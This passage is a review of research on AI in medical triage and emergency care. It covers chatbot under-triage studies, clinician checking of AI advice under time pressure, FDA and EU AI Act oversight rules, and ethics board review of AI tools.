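ChatGPT Health can also show a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. In the main test, one vignette about suicidal thoughts triggered the banner in all 16 variants, but in none of them when normal laboratory results were added. At a reviewer's request, the team extended this part of the test to seven scenarios.

| Suicidal thoughts in the scenario | Scenarios | Banner appeared |
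|---|---|---|
| Active, with a method in mind | 3 | 16 of 96 responses |
| Active, without a method | 3 | 23 of 96 responses |
| Passive, such as wishing not to wake up | 1 | 2 of 32 responses |

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as inverted, because the banner appeared more often for people who had not thought of a method. The counts only weakly support this claim. In each of the first two groups, a single scenario produced every banner, so replacing one scenario could reverse the order. There is much stronger evidence that the banner is unreliable, since it never appeared in 64 responses to two scenarios where the person had a method in mind. The banner is separate from the triage advice. In the vignette that first revealed the problem, that advice was the same with and without the laboratory results.

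### One letter or a written answer

A reviewer had also objected to making the chatbot answer with a letter, since people who use a chatbot normally get advice in sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the format because it made scoring consistent, and listed it as a limitation. OpenAI objected more broadly, telling Pulse, a British publication for GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health.

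In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report two studies of how much the format matters. Both studies used general-purpose models through programming interfaces rather than ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia, where the team works.

The team wrote the first study's 17 scenarios with the help of language models. For one asthma case, they changed only the answer format and ran each format 25 times per model.

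| Model | Chose emergency care when limited to a letter | Recommended emergency care in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models therefore went from 0–24% correct to 100% when they were no longer forced to answer with a letter. Chance cannot explain a change that large, but the result comes from only one patient case. On the symptoms-only asthma vignette from the Mount Sinai study, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in all 16 variants despite the forced letter. The same model, with a similar answer format, thus gave nearly opposite results on two descriptions of the same disease.

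The same set of checks showed that a reassuring remark can greatly affect whether a model recommends emergency care. On the original ketoacidosis vignette without measurements, Claude Opus 4.6 chose emergency care in all eight variants with no such remark, but in only one of eight with it.

### Four formats, the same four vignettes

The second study tested six models on all 60 original vignettes, using only the standard variant of each. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, keeping every fact. A physician checked the rewrites and had eight replaced. The team then tested both the original and the patient-style wording with letter answers and with free-text answers. Two language models sorted the free-text answers into the four triage levels.

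| Wording | Answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

In the original format, the models failed in eight of 48 responses (17%), all on the asthma vignette without measurements. When they answered the patient-style messages in free text, the failure rate was 50%, almost the same as the Mount Sinai figure. When they had to answer those messages with a letter, the failure rate was 21%.

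Most of this difference seems to come from a gap in the scale. Level C means within 24 to 48 hours, level D means now, and no level means "today". In free text, the models typically told the asthma patient to get care the same day, within hours. They told the patient with possible ketoacidosis to check glucose and ketones, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if the patient couldn't get them. The judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they recorded this kind of advice as C.

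Whether such advice is safe depends on the patient. Someone with a working meter may get to hospital just as quickly, while someone too unwell to follow a list of conditions may not. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also point out that each format produced a new response. Requiring a model to answer with a letter may have changed both what it recommended and how the judges scored it, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

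About 60% of the free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient had not said, and 37% included at least one question. In real use, the patient could reply. The team therefore calls for tests with several turns, in which testers prepare the patient's answers in advance so that the model can get missing information before it gives advice.

Instructions to the model also affected the results. In a small extra test, the team told the models to act as an experienced clinician and to judge a condition's seriousness and urgency separately. GPT-5.3 Instant then gave an acceptable answer for 90.0% of the patient-style vignettes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 66.7%, well below its scores in the four main formats. Each result comes from a single run.

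### Why the two studies disagree

Across all 17 scenarios in the first study, patient-style messages with free-text answers produced 70.1% correct answers, compared with 63.6% for the exam format. In the second study, they produced slightly fewer correct answers than the exam format, 78.7% compared with 81.8%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons.

- The first study used its own scenarios, and some of its patient-style messages left out measurements. The second kept every fact from the original vignettes.
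- The first study removed the background instructions and the answer format together. The second changed fewer things at once.
- Scoring free text means squeezing a detailed answer into one of four levels, which can make good advice look wrong.

The first two reasons are convincing. The third explains why free text can score badly, but not why the direction changed, because both studies used language models to judge free text but read the letters directly. The differences are less certain than their p-values suggest. The main tests treated each pairing of model and vignette as independent, although six models answered the same vignettes and each scenario appeared twice. The team acknowledges this and plans an analysis that groups related results.

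An earlier version of the paper reported only the first study and attributed the results to the format rather than the models' ability. The current version claims only that the format affects the measured result, which the evidence supports well.

### What the replication says about ChatGPT Health

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that their 17% under-triage rate should not be compared with 52%, because they ran only the standard variant of each vignette. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four standard variants, or 25%.

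That comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should. On the asthma vignette without measurements, it recommended emergency care for only one of the 16 variants, the standard one. Race, gender and the other changes had little clear effect on these cases, so the standard variant is better treated as one of 16 samples, which in this case happened to give a favorable result. Using all the variants gives a more reliable picture of how ChatGPT Health handled these particular patients.

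On the vignettes with measurements, in the original format, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 13 of 16 responses and the ketoacidosis patient in 5 of 16. The six models in the replication were given the same format and sent both patients to the emergency department in all 24 runs, so the format cannot fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors. One possible reason for the difference is that ChatGPT Health was running on a smaller model, which the Mount Sinai team's log lists as a version of GPT-5 mini.

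ChatGPT Health is easier to defend on the asthma vignette without measurements, which omitted the worrying readings but kept the emergency label. The physician who audited the replication did not think emergency care was the only reasonable advice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. If other doctors agree, 15 of the 33 original failures came from a debatable reference answer. The emergency label is harder to dispute in the version with measurements because the patient's carbon dioxide was raised.

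### Psychiatric emergencies in 15 chatbots

In March and April 2026, another team tested triage with many more emergency scenarios. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 vignettes about problems such as psychosis, eating disorders, confusion and suicidal thoughts, with 28 at each of four levels from routine care to immediate assessment. A language model wrote the vignettes to the team's specification, and a psychiatrist checked them all.

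Each chatbot received each vignette as one long message containing all the relevant facts. The chatbots under-triaged the emergency in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Five of the planned 420 responses were missing, and counting them as failures would raise the rate to 6.7%.

The published 95% interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the analysis accounted for related vignettes and repeated use of the same chatbots. Treating all 415 responses as independent would have given an interval of about 4% to 8%. Results for individual chatbots are even less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed none of its 28 emergencies, but its true failure rate on similar cases could be as high as 12%.

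In the missed emergencies, the chatbots often identified that someone was deteriorating badly or could no longer stay safe, but assigned a less urgent level because the person had no active suicidal intent or was not violent. ChatGPT Health also gave weight to the absence of a familiar danger sign in the asthma case, where the patient could still speak.

These low rates came with frequent overstatement of urgency, which accounted for 763 of the 786 wrong answers. When the reference answer was assessment within a week, the chatbots were right only 19.6% of the time, and four of them never chose that level. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more. Testers therefore need to report both kinds of error, just as hospitals need to measure both omissions and unnecessary tests.

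Some of these errors may be differences of opinion. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes, with at least five ratings for each, and two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed only 63% of the time. Clinicians and chatbots agreed 58% of the time. On vignettes that at least three-quarters of the clinicians called emergencies, 35 of the chatbots' 430 responses (8.1%) under-triaged the case.

The answer format mattered less in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study than in the replication. When they removed the four levels from the instructions and asked for one sentence of advice, the chatbots recognised 96.2% of emergencies, compared with 94.4% before. The judges again classified "today" as the 24-to-48-hour level, so the chatbots must usually have named emergency services or the emergency department. The effect of format therefore seems to depend on the cases and the instructions.

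The study tested the underlying models, not the consumer products, which add their own instructions and safety features. Two of its authors work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings. The study's 5.5% is not directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's 52% because the patients, models and instructions all differed.

### Later tests

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the 960 Mount Sinai prompts to OpenEvidence, the search-based tool for doctors. Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang had also worked on the original study. OpenEvidence under-triaged eight of the 64 emergency responses (12.5%), all to prompts without measurements. It told people to seek unnecessary care in 68.0% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home, about as often as ChatGPT Health had. It declined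 to choose a level in another 65 responses, none of them to emergencies.

OpenEvidence did better on these prompts, but the comparison is still based on the same two emergencies. OpenEvidence is also intended for doctors, who can examine the patient if it gives no triage level, whereas a member of the public may be left without advice.

Newer models have also missed urgent cases in other tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems and found under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. Even if those responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT-5.5's under-triage rate would be about 3% to 19%.

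The heavy bias towards urgency that Weilnhammer and colleagues found is not universal either. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, three chatbots under-triaged in 10.0% to 22.2% of their responses and over-triaged in 7.8% to 11.1%. These percentages cover all levels of urgency, so they are not rates of missed emergencies, but they show that a developer cannot assume a chatbot will err on the side of caution.

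## Time-critical care: whether a doctor can check the advice in time

Someone who asks a chatbot about an asthma attack at home usually has no clinician to check the answer. A badly injured child in a resuscitation room may have half a dozen clinicians around the bed, but they may have only a minute or two to choose a treatment. They can protect the child from bad advice only if one of them notices that it is wrong before the team follows it.

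*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines two time-critical decisions in the care of injured children: whether to transfuse blood and whether the child needs a neurosurgical procedure. Severe blood loss and brain injury are among the most common causes of preventable death in these patients.

### Twelve cases against the clock

The 35 participants came from six American hospital systems, and nearly all were surgeons, emergency physicians or critical care physicians. Each watched 12 video vignettes based on real patients at a children's hospital in Washington. In each video, a voice read the ambulance report and then the examination findings, for an average of 91 seconds, while the screen showed a vital-signs monitor and a countdown clock. Participants had until 30 seconds after the voice stopped to decide which interventions the child needed.

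Mastrianni and colleagues chose hard cases, using statistical risk models to find patients for whom one of the two decisions was borderline. For transfusion, two physicians reviewed each chart separately to set the reference answer, and the team dropped four cases on which they disagreed. For neurosurgery, the reference answer was whether the child actually had a procedure, which is a weaker standard because the original surgeons could have been wrong.

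| Condition | Vignettes per participant | What the screen added |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | Nothing |
| AI information | 3 | Findings as the voice reported them, with abnormal values marked |
| AI information and recommendations | 6 | The same findings, then a risk estimate and a recommendation on each decision once the voice stopped |

The researchers, not a working AI, wrote the recommendations on the display, so that each participant would be assigned nine correct ones and three wrong ones, an accuracy of 75%. The wrong ones were plausible because they all concerned borderline decisions. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

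The analysis covered 816 decisions by 34 people, after excluding one participant who had trouble with the videos. Without AI, about 56% of decisions were correct. Compared with no AI, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high when the AI gave both information and recommendations (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), which is compatible with no benefit. The direct comparison between the two AI displays was also inconclusive, so the experiment does not establish that the recommendations were what helped.

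A participant who followed every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, compared with roughly 65% for the clinicians who had the full display. The researchers chose the 75% figure, so it doesn't measure how good a real system would be. But the comparison shows that a clinician's check can lower accuracy when the cases are so hard that unaided clinicians do little better than chance.

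### Right advice, wrong advice and advice that came too late

In a third of the decisions for which a recommendation was due, the clinician had answered and moved on to the next patient before it appeared.

| | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 306 | 102 |
| Clinician moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Recommendation appeared | 203 | 71 |
| Final answer right | 132 (65%) | 36 (51%) |
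| Final answer wrong | 69 | 34 |
| No answer in time | 2 | 1 |

Wrong recommendations appeared only on borderline decisions, which clinicians found much harder anyway, so the gap between 65% and 51% may not be due to bad advice. Across all 408 decisions, Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant effect of whether the recommendation was correct.

Changes of mind are more informative. Clinicians had already answered wrongly in 66 decisions when a correct recommendation appeared, and they corrected 15 of them. In the 31 decisions where they had the right answer before seeing a wrong recommendation, they abandoned it twice (6%, 95% Wilson interval 2% to 21%). These clinicians showed little automation bias once they had committed to an answer, but the same firmness led them to keep 51 wrong answers despite correct advice. In another 12 decisions, clinicians first answered after seeing a wrong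 recommendation, and half of those answers were wrong.

The two AI displays were identical until the voice stopped, yet answers that clinicians chose before then and kept were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% of the time with information alone. A little of this gap arises because clinicians in the recommendation condition later corrected some early wrong answers, so those answers weren't counted in the 64% figure. The recommendations can't explain the rest, because nobody had seen them yet. It may be due to chance or to differences between the vignettes in each condition, and either would make the odds ratio of 1.80 less convincing as evidence of an overall benefit.

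Clinicians gave a first answer before hearing the examination findings in about half of all decisions, and they changed only 11% of their first answers. A system that waits for all the findings will therefore often advise someone who has already decided. A system that advises earlier will have more influence, but more of its advice will be wrong because it has less information.

Participants also disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. Eighteen said they had considered them and twelve said they had ignored them, some because nobody had told them how the system was trained. Several worried about the legal consequences of overriding it. A surgical resident wrote that in real time, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". The experiment could not test that fear, because participants worked alone and would not have to explain their decisions to a patient, colleague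 or lawyer.

### A simulator in which the patient gets worse

The trauma videos ran at the same pace whatever the participant did. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026), the simulated patient's condition changed with time and treatment. The study connected Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that newer versions have since replaced, to BodyInteract, a simulator for training and certifying clinicians. The model worked through the same interface as a human user, with screenshots, sounds and text, and could question the patient, order tests, give drugs and call specialists.

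The paper describes the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The patient's true condition is hidden, and the decision maker updates their beliefs about it after each test result. Every action either gathers information or treats the patient. Test results take time, and the condition may worsen in the meantime. For example, someone with bleeding inside the skull should not wait 30 minutes for a heart ultrasound. A good policy orders a test only when its result is likely to improve treatment enough to outweigh the harm of waiting. Meincke and colleagues used this framework to compare the model's choices with people's, but did not calculate the best policy.

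The four cases were low blood sugar at home, and pneumonia, stroke and heart failure in an emergency room. The model was compared with more than 14,000 runs by medical students and one emergency physician. According to *New White Paper*, a summary from the Mack Institute, the business school institute that supported the work, the model completed cases about as often as the students or more often, and substantially faster, with similar diagnostic accuracy. It ordered more tests than the physician and communicated less with patients than the physician or the students did.

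The 14,000 student runs can't make up for having only four cases. Even if the model had succeeded every time on all four, the formula for consecutive passes would still allow a failure rate of up to 53% on similar cases. If the model and the students were equally good across emergencies in general, the model would still do better than them on all four cases one time in sixteen by chance.

Comparison with a single physician is even weaker evidence. Doctors vary widely in how many tests they order, so one person's choices can't show whether the model ordered more than experts usually do. This physician had also reviewed and approved the cases beforehand, and someone who already knows the diagnosis needs fewer tests to reach it. The study can support the claim that a general-purpose model is able to take an emergency from arrival to stabilisation without a human choosing each step.

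The model's stated confidence also matched its accuracy fairly well, and Meincke and colleagues hope this could help future models recognise when to defer to a person. But the finding rests on the three emergency-room cases, and a model that is well calibrated on pneumonia may be badly calibrated on a disease it has misunderstood. The researchers do not recommend unsupervised use.

If such a model really is faster than people, requiring a person to approve each step gives up some of the advantage.

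### Doctors who stopped opening the software

Real emergency departments add another difficulty, because doctors can check advice only if they look at it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an October 2026 *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. The study followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had access to the software.

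| Measure | Result reported by Yesil |
|---|---|
| Sampled outputs that experts judged appropriate | 99 of 100 |
| Adverse events detected | 0 |
| Share of use at the start and end of the study | 68%, then 30% |
| Odds of opening the software, per extra hour on shift | 0.72 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.83) |
| Average length of stay | 4.9 hours in both units |
| Difference in consultation time | 9.4 minutes shorter with the software (p = 0.077) |

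Use of the software fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, perhaps because the novelty wore off. Within each shift, doctors also became less likely to open it the longer they had been at work. At an odds ratio of 0.72 per hour, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the second decline to fatigue. That is plausible, but crowding may also build up over a shift, and an observational comparison can't easily separate the two effects. Doctors were more likely to use the software when a case involved a radiology consultation (odds ratio 2.98), which suggests they used it where they thought it was worth their time.

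The study appears to be the observational cohort in two wings of the Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel, described in a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025). If so, patients were not assigned to the wings at random, and differences in patients or staff could hide a benefit or create the appearance of one. Low use would also reduce the average effect. If doctors opened the software for half of their patients and it saved 30 minutes each time, the average saving across all patients would be 15 minutes.

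The developers have made much larger claims. Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026) reports their claim that the hospital's system, there spelled Shaked, cut the time needed to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. The article mentions no comparison group. The study may have used different measures and periods, but its controlled comparison, which found identical lengths of stay, is better evidence than a developer's before-and-after impression. The article also describes a 13-year-old with muscle pain whose blood tests led the system to warn of dangerously low potassium. The case shows what the software can contribute, but not how often its alerts deserve attention, which would require a count of false alarms.

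The safety results are only partly reassuring. One inappropriate output in 100 is compatible with a true rate between 0.2% and 5.4%. If about half of the 1,138 patients were in the unit with the software, the absence of adverse events among them would be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.5%. Doctors also often hadn't opened the software, so the absence of adverse events is weaker evidence that its advice is safe. They were least likely to see that advice late in a shift, when tired doctors may need a second opinion most.

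### What the law asks of the clinician's check

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, whether decision-support software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its advice. Software for health professionals can be exempt from device regulation if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

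The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains how the agency applies these conditions. To make independent review possible, the FDA advises developers to describe the software's inputs, logic, underlying data and validation in plain language. Software for time-critical decisions does not qualify for the exemption because, the FDA reasons, a clinician in a hurry is more prone to automation bias and may have no time to review the advice. The trauma display would therefore probably be a device if a company sold it with a working model.

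In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. Previously, developers had to offer a list of options to avoid regulation. The change does not help developers of emergency software much, because the clinician must still have enough time to review the basis for the advice.

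A product outside the exemption is not banned, but the FDA can require its developer to provide evidence that it is safe and effective. This seems sensible, because somebody should check more beforehand when a doctor can check less at the bedside. It also fits what doctors want to see in an emergency. When Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians before designing their displays, 17 wanted the recommended intervention on the screen, but only three wanted details of the model's performance. A doctor can read those details before a shift, though knowing that a model is usually right does little to help the doctor spot a patient for whom it is wrong.

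The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach. Its Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
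- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. It sets no minimum time for review, so a hospital could give a doctor every power the article lists but only twenty seconds to use them. A strict reading of "effectively" would rule that out, but regulators and courts have not yet said how much time is enough.

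These duties are also not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, effective from 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety certification, including many medical devices. European device law applies in the meantime.

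### Approval before action

In the most familiar design, the software proposes a treatment and a clinician must approve it. An earlier version of the Rambam registration, as copied by Veeva, required a senior physician to approve any decision based on the model's recommendation. This is the safest design when waiting is harmless, because nothing is done to the patient until someone agrees.

In an emergency, the wait has a price. A rough calculation gives the longest review worth having:

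maximum delay = (error rate × share of errors caught × harm per error) / harm per minute of delay

Suppose the software is wrong for 2% of patients, the reviewer catches 80% of those errors, and each uncaught error adds 10 percentage points to the risk of death. Review then prevents 1.6 deaths per 1,000 patients. If every minute of delay causes 0.5 deaths per 1,000, the review does more good than harm only if it takes less than 3.2 minutes. If a hurried reviewer catches just 30% of the errors, the limit drops to 1.2 minutes. These figures are invented and leave out the harm from rejecting good advice, which would shorten the limit further. In the trauma experiment, participants kept a wrong answer despite good advice far more often than they gave up a right one.

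Doctors are most likely to miss errors of omission, such as a failure to suggest a transfusion. They can also start approving advice out of habit. According to Shahaf (2026), in *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("Humans Err More"), Shahar Shelly, who led the development of Shaked, fears that doctors will gradually lose the ability to think without help. As a partial remedy, he would design the system to leave one step of each decision for the doctor to complete. That would make it harder to approve advice without thinking, but it would also add time, so it suits a decision about admission better than one about a collapsing patient.

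### Action with a right to stop

The software can instead start treatment at once while a clinician watches and intervenes if necessary. A slow check then harms only patients who receive the wrong treatment, and how much it harms them depends on whether anyone can undo that treatment. A nurse can turn down an infusion of noradrenaline, and its effect fades within minutes, but nobody can withdraw a large injection of a clot-dissolving drug if the patient turns out to be bleeding into the brain.

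Doctors in the simulated sepsis ward stopped most of the dangerous doses, but they had no other patients and no time limit. The experience at Rambam suggests that attention is hard to sustain over a real shift, and the right to intervene helps little if the doctor isn't watching. An alarm can help doctors catch obviously extreme actions, but it won't alert them to a treatment that the software should have started and didn't.

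Stopping the software can be dangerous too. If it has been maintaining a patient's blood pressure with a vasopressor, stopping the drug abruptly may cause a collapse. The "safe state" that Article 14 calls for would have to be something like continuing the last dose a clinician accepted until somebody takes over.

### Fixed limits set in advance

Specialists can also decide beforehand, without time pressure, what the software may do alone. An automated external defibrillator, for example, allows a shock only when it detects certain heart rhythms, so a bystander can use it without a doctor's approval. For sepsis, a hospital might let software adjust a vasopressor dose in small steps up to a maximum, and require it to call a doctor if the patient's blood pressure stayed low.

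Treatment within the limits is not delayed. Once it reaches a limit, the patient waits for a clinician, who then has to catch up on a case that has already gone badly. A cap that is right for most people will also hold back treatment for the rare patient who needs an unusually high dose, an error of omission built into the rules. Errors of commission can still occur within the limits. For example, a standard litre of fluid may be well below the cap and still harm someone with a failing heart.

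A limit is much easier to test than a model's judgement. If a simple, separate program enforces the maximum dose, engineers can check every value it might receive. This shows only that the program blocks doses above the maximum, so clinical testing is still needed to assess whether the model chooses appropriate doses below the maximum.

The designs work best together. Every hospital should use fixed limits to block the most serious foreseeable errors, because these limits don't depend on a tired doctor's attention. Within those limits, software could reasonably act first when a clinician is at the bedside and can quickly reverse the treatment. Irreversible treatment should wait for approval unless good evidence shows that waiting does more harm than the errors it would prevent, as is the case with defibrillators.

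Such evidence is scarce because most tests neither penalize the reviewer for delay nor give them other patients to look after. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* proposes a virtual hospital where patients deteriorate if tests are late, tests for one patient use up capacity that others need, and several emergencies can happen at once or a system can fail. The simulator is designed to score language models, but if clinicians were added, researchers could run the same emergency under each design and count both the minutes lost and the errors caught.

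## Unproven treatments: ethics boards and physicians' judgement

Doctors who check an AI's advice about a fluid dose or a defibrillator know from experience what those treatments do. If a treatment is unproven, they have to learn from the patients who receive it whether it works. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two online experiments to test how well physicians did this after an AI had wrongly told them which patients would benefit most.

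### Sixty patients and a worthless label

The experiments involved 223 physicians, 105 in the first and 118 in the second. They read about a rare disease called Lyndsay syndrome and a drug still under development, both invented. An AI, also invented, had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The patients appeared one at a time in random order. For each one, the physician saw only the label, decided whether to give the drug, and then found out whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, the physician rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

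The labels were useless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, it raised the recovery rate from 20% to 70%. In the second, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The researchers took the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug as the correct rating.

| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
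| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effect of the label on treatment (d) | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Effect of the label on ratings (d) | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Here d is the average gap between a physician's figures for the two groups, divided by the standard deviation of that gap. Values above 0.8 conventionally count as large.

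When the drug worked, the average physician withheld it from 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients but from only three of the others. Because of these errors of omission, the "less sensitive" group would miss about five more recoveries than the others. When the drug did nothing, physicians still gave it to more than half of all patients.

The ratings are more worrying than the choices. The drug's true effect was 50 points in one experiment and zero in the other, yet the average ratings differed by only two to four points. This is probably because many physicians judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, which was 70% in both experiments, and gave too little weight to how often patients recovered without it. The "less sensitive" label, or the smaller number of doses it led to, must also have mattered, because physicians rated the drug lower for patients with that label even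 though they recovered just as often on it.

The physicians' choices gave them few patients to compare. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated. The two groups together, however, had about 35 treated patients and 25 untreated ones. With that many patients, a careful estimate of a useless drug's effect would usually fall within about 23 points of zero. Because the scale had no negative values, even careful ratings would have averaged slightly above zero, but not as high as 47 or 68.

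In the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Vinas and colleagues had expected those who trusted it more to follow its labels more closely, but found no significant relationship. Distrust of AI may therefore offer little protection, although a study of about 100 people could have missed a modest effect.

An online task this simple can't show how often doctors make the same mistake in clinics. The participants self-reported their profession on a survey platform. They had no access to medical histories, colleagues or real patients, and could choose between only two options. Nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, and the researchers accept that deferring to it may have been reasonable for a disease the participants had never heard of. No group saw unlabelled patients or labels from a human specialist, so the experiments don't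 show that an AI's labels mislead doctors more than a specialist's would.

The physician also saw the label before forming a judgement. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. Judging first would not have helped in this task, because only the label distinguished one patient from another. Comparing treated and untreated patients exposed the error. A doctor cannot make that comparison with one patient and may not think to make it with sixty, which is a strong reason to test unproven treatments in properly designed studies.

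### The treatment, the software or both

Either the treatment or the software may be experimental, and a review of one does not cover the other.

| | Software proven for this use | Software unproven for this use |
|---|---|---|
| **Established treatment** | Ordinary care: the attending clinician reviews the advice and the hospital monitors the software | The hospital should test the software first, and an ethics board reviews any research on patients |
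| **Unproven treatment** | The treatment needs a trial with board review, or a legal route for individual patients | The treatment needs the same review, and the board should assess the software as a second source of risk |

Repurposed drugs, which doctors already use for one disease and software proposes for another, don't fit neatly into the table. The FDA treats any use of a drug as an experiment except the use of a marketed drug in medical practice. Suppose software suggests an approved arthritis drug for a patient with a rare blood disease. The physician normally needs no permission from the FDA or an ethics board to give it to that one patient, even if nobody has tested either the drug or the software for that purpose.

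### When using an AI tool counts as research

US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) explains that a project to improve a hospital's own services usually does not meet this definition, but may if the hospital intends to apply the lessons more widely. If two hospitals used the same software on similar patients, it is therefore possible that only one would need ethics board review.

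The framework gives boards seven questions. The first two are whether the project is research and whether it involves living people or their identifiable records. If either answer is no, the project generally needs no board review. The third question separates software that helps to run a study, for example by transcribing interviews, from software that is itself the intervention. For an intervention, the board then considers:

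- what the researchers know about the algorithm and its intended use;
- whether anyone has analysed its risks;
- whether the project qualifies for an exemption;
- whether the risk is more than minimal, meaning greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations.

If the risk is more than minimal, the full board has to review the study. Software that influences treatment for a serious disease will usually exceed that level.

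Research on old medical records often does not receive full ethics board review. An advisory committee to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) warned in *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI researchers rely on exemptions not designed for AI. It concluded that much of this research follows the rules but may not protect people adequately. HHS describes such papers as advisory, so ethics boards do not have to follow them.

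Allen and colleagues, a group based partly in Oxford, would make review depend on risk instead of the hospital's purpose. A hospital would first check that the software has a scientific rationale, then look for practical, ethical and legal obstacles, and then estimate the harms:

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm × uncertainty

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and uncertainty is 1 divided by confidence, so halving the confidence doubles the risk. This makes sense for harms, but the proposal calculates expected benefit the same way, so an unproven benefit would count for more than a proven one of the same size. Dividing the benefit by the uncertainty would make more sense, especially for an untested drug.

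| Class | Examples | Ethics approval | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Writing discharge summaries, reading scans | Not needed | Routine use with monitoring |
| Innovative | Judging urgency in emergency departments, allocating donor livers | Needed | A comparative study, such as a randomised trial |
| Experimental | Choosing embryos for IVF | Needed | A small early study in live use |

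The group deliberately sets no numerical boundaries between the classes, so two hospitals could classify the same tool differently. Innovative tools also skip the small early study, which McCulloch and colleagues consider unethical to omit. Skipping it seems too lenient for software that allocates livers. Still, risk is a better basis for review than purpose, because a patient faces the same danger whether or not the hospital plans to publish its results.

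### An ethics board's review, step by step

A hospital might want to test an unapproved drug for a dangerous inflammatory disease and use new software to predict who will respond. The ethics board must first establish what the software will do. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) recommends a written statement of the software's function, its intended patients, its setting and the decisions that nobody may base on it. For this trial, the statement might allow the software to predict responses in adults but not to exclude anyone from the study.

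The board then weighs the risks and benefits of both the drug and the software, because a toxic drug is still unsafe when the software is accurate, and a good drug helps less if the software recommends it for the wrong patients.

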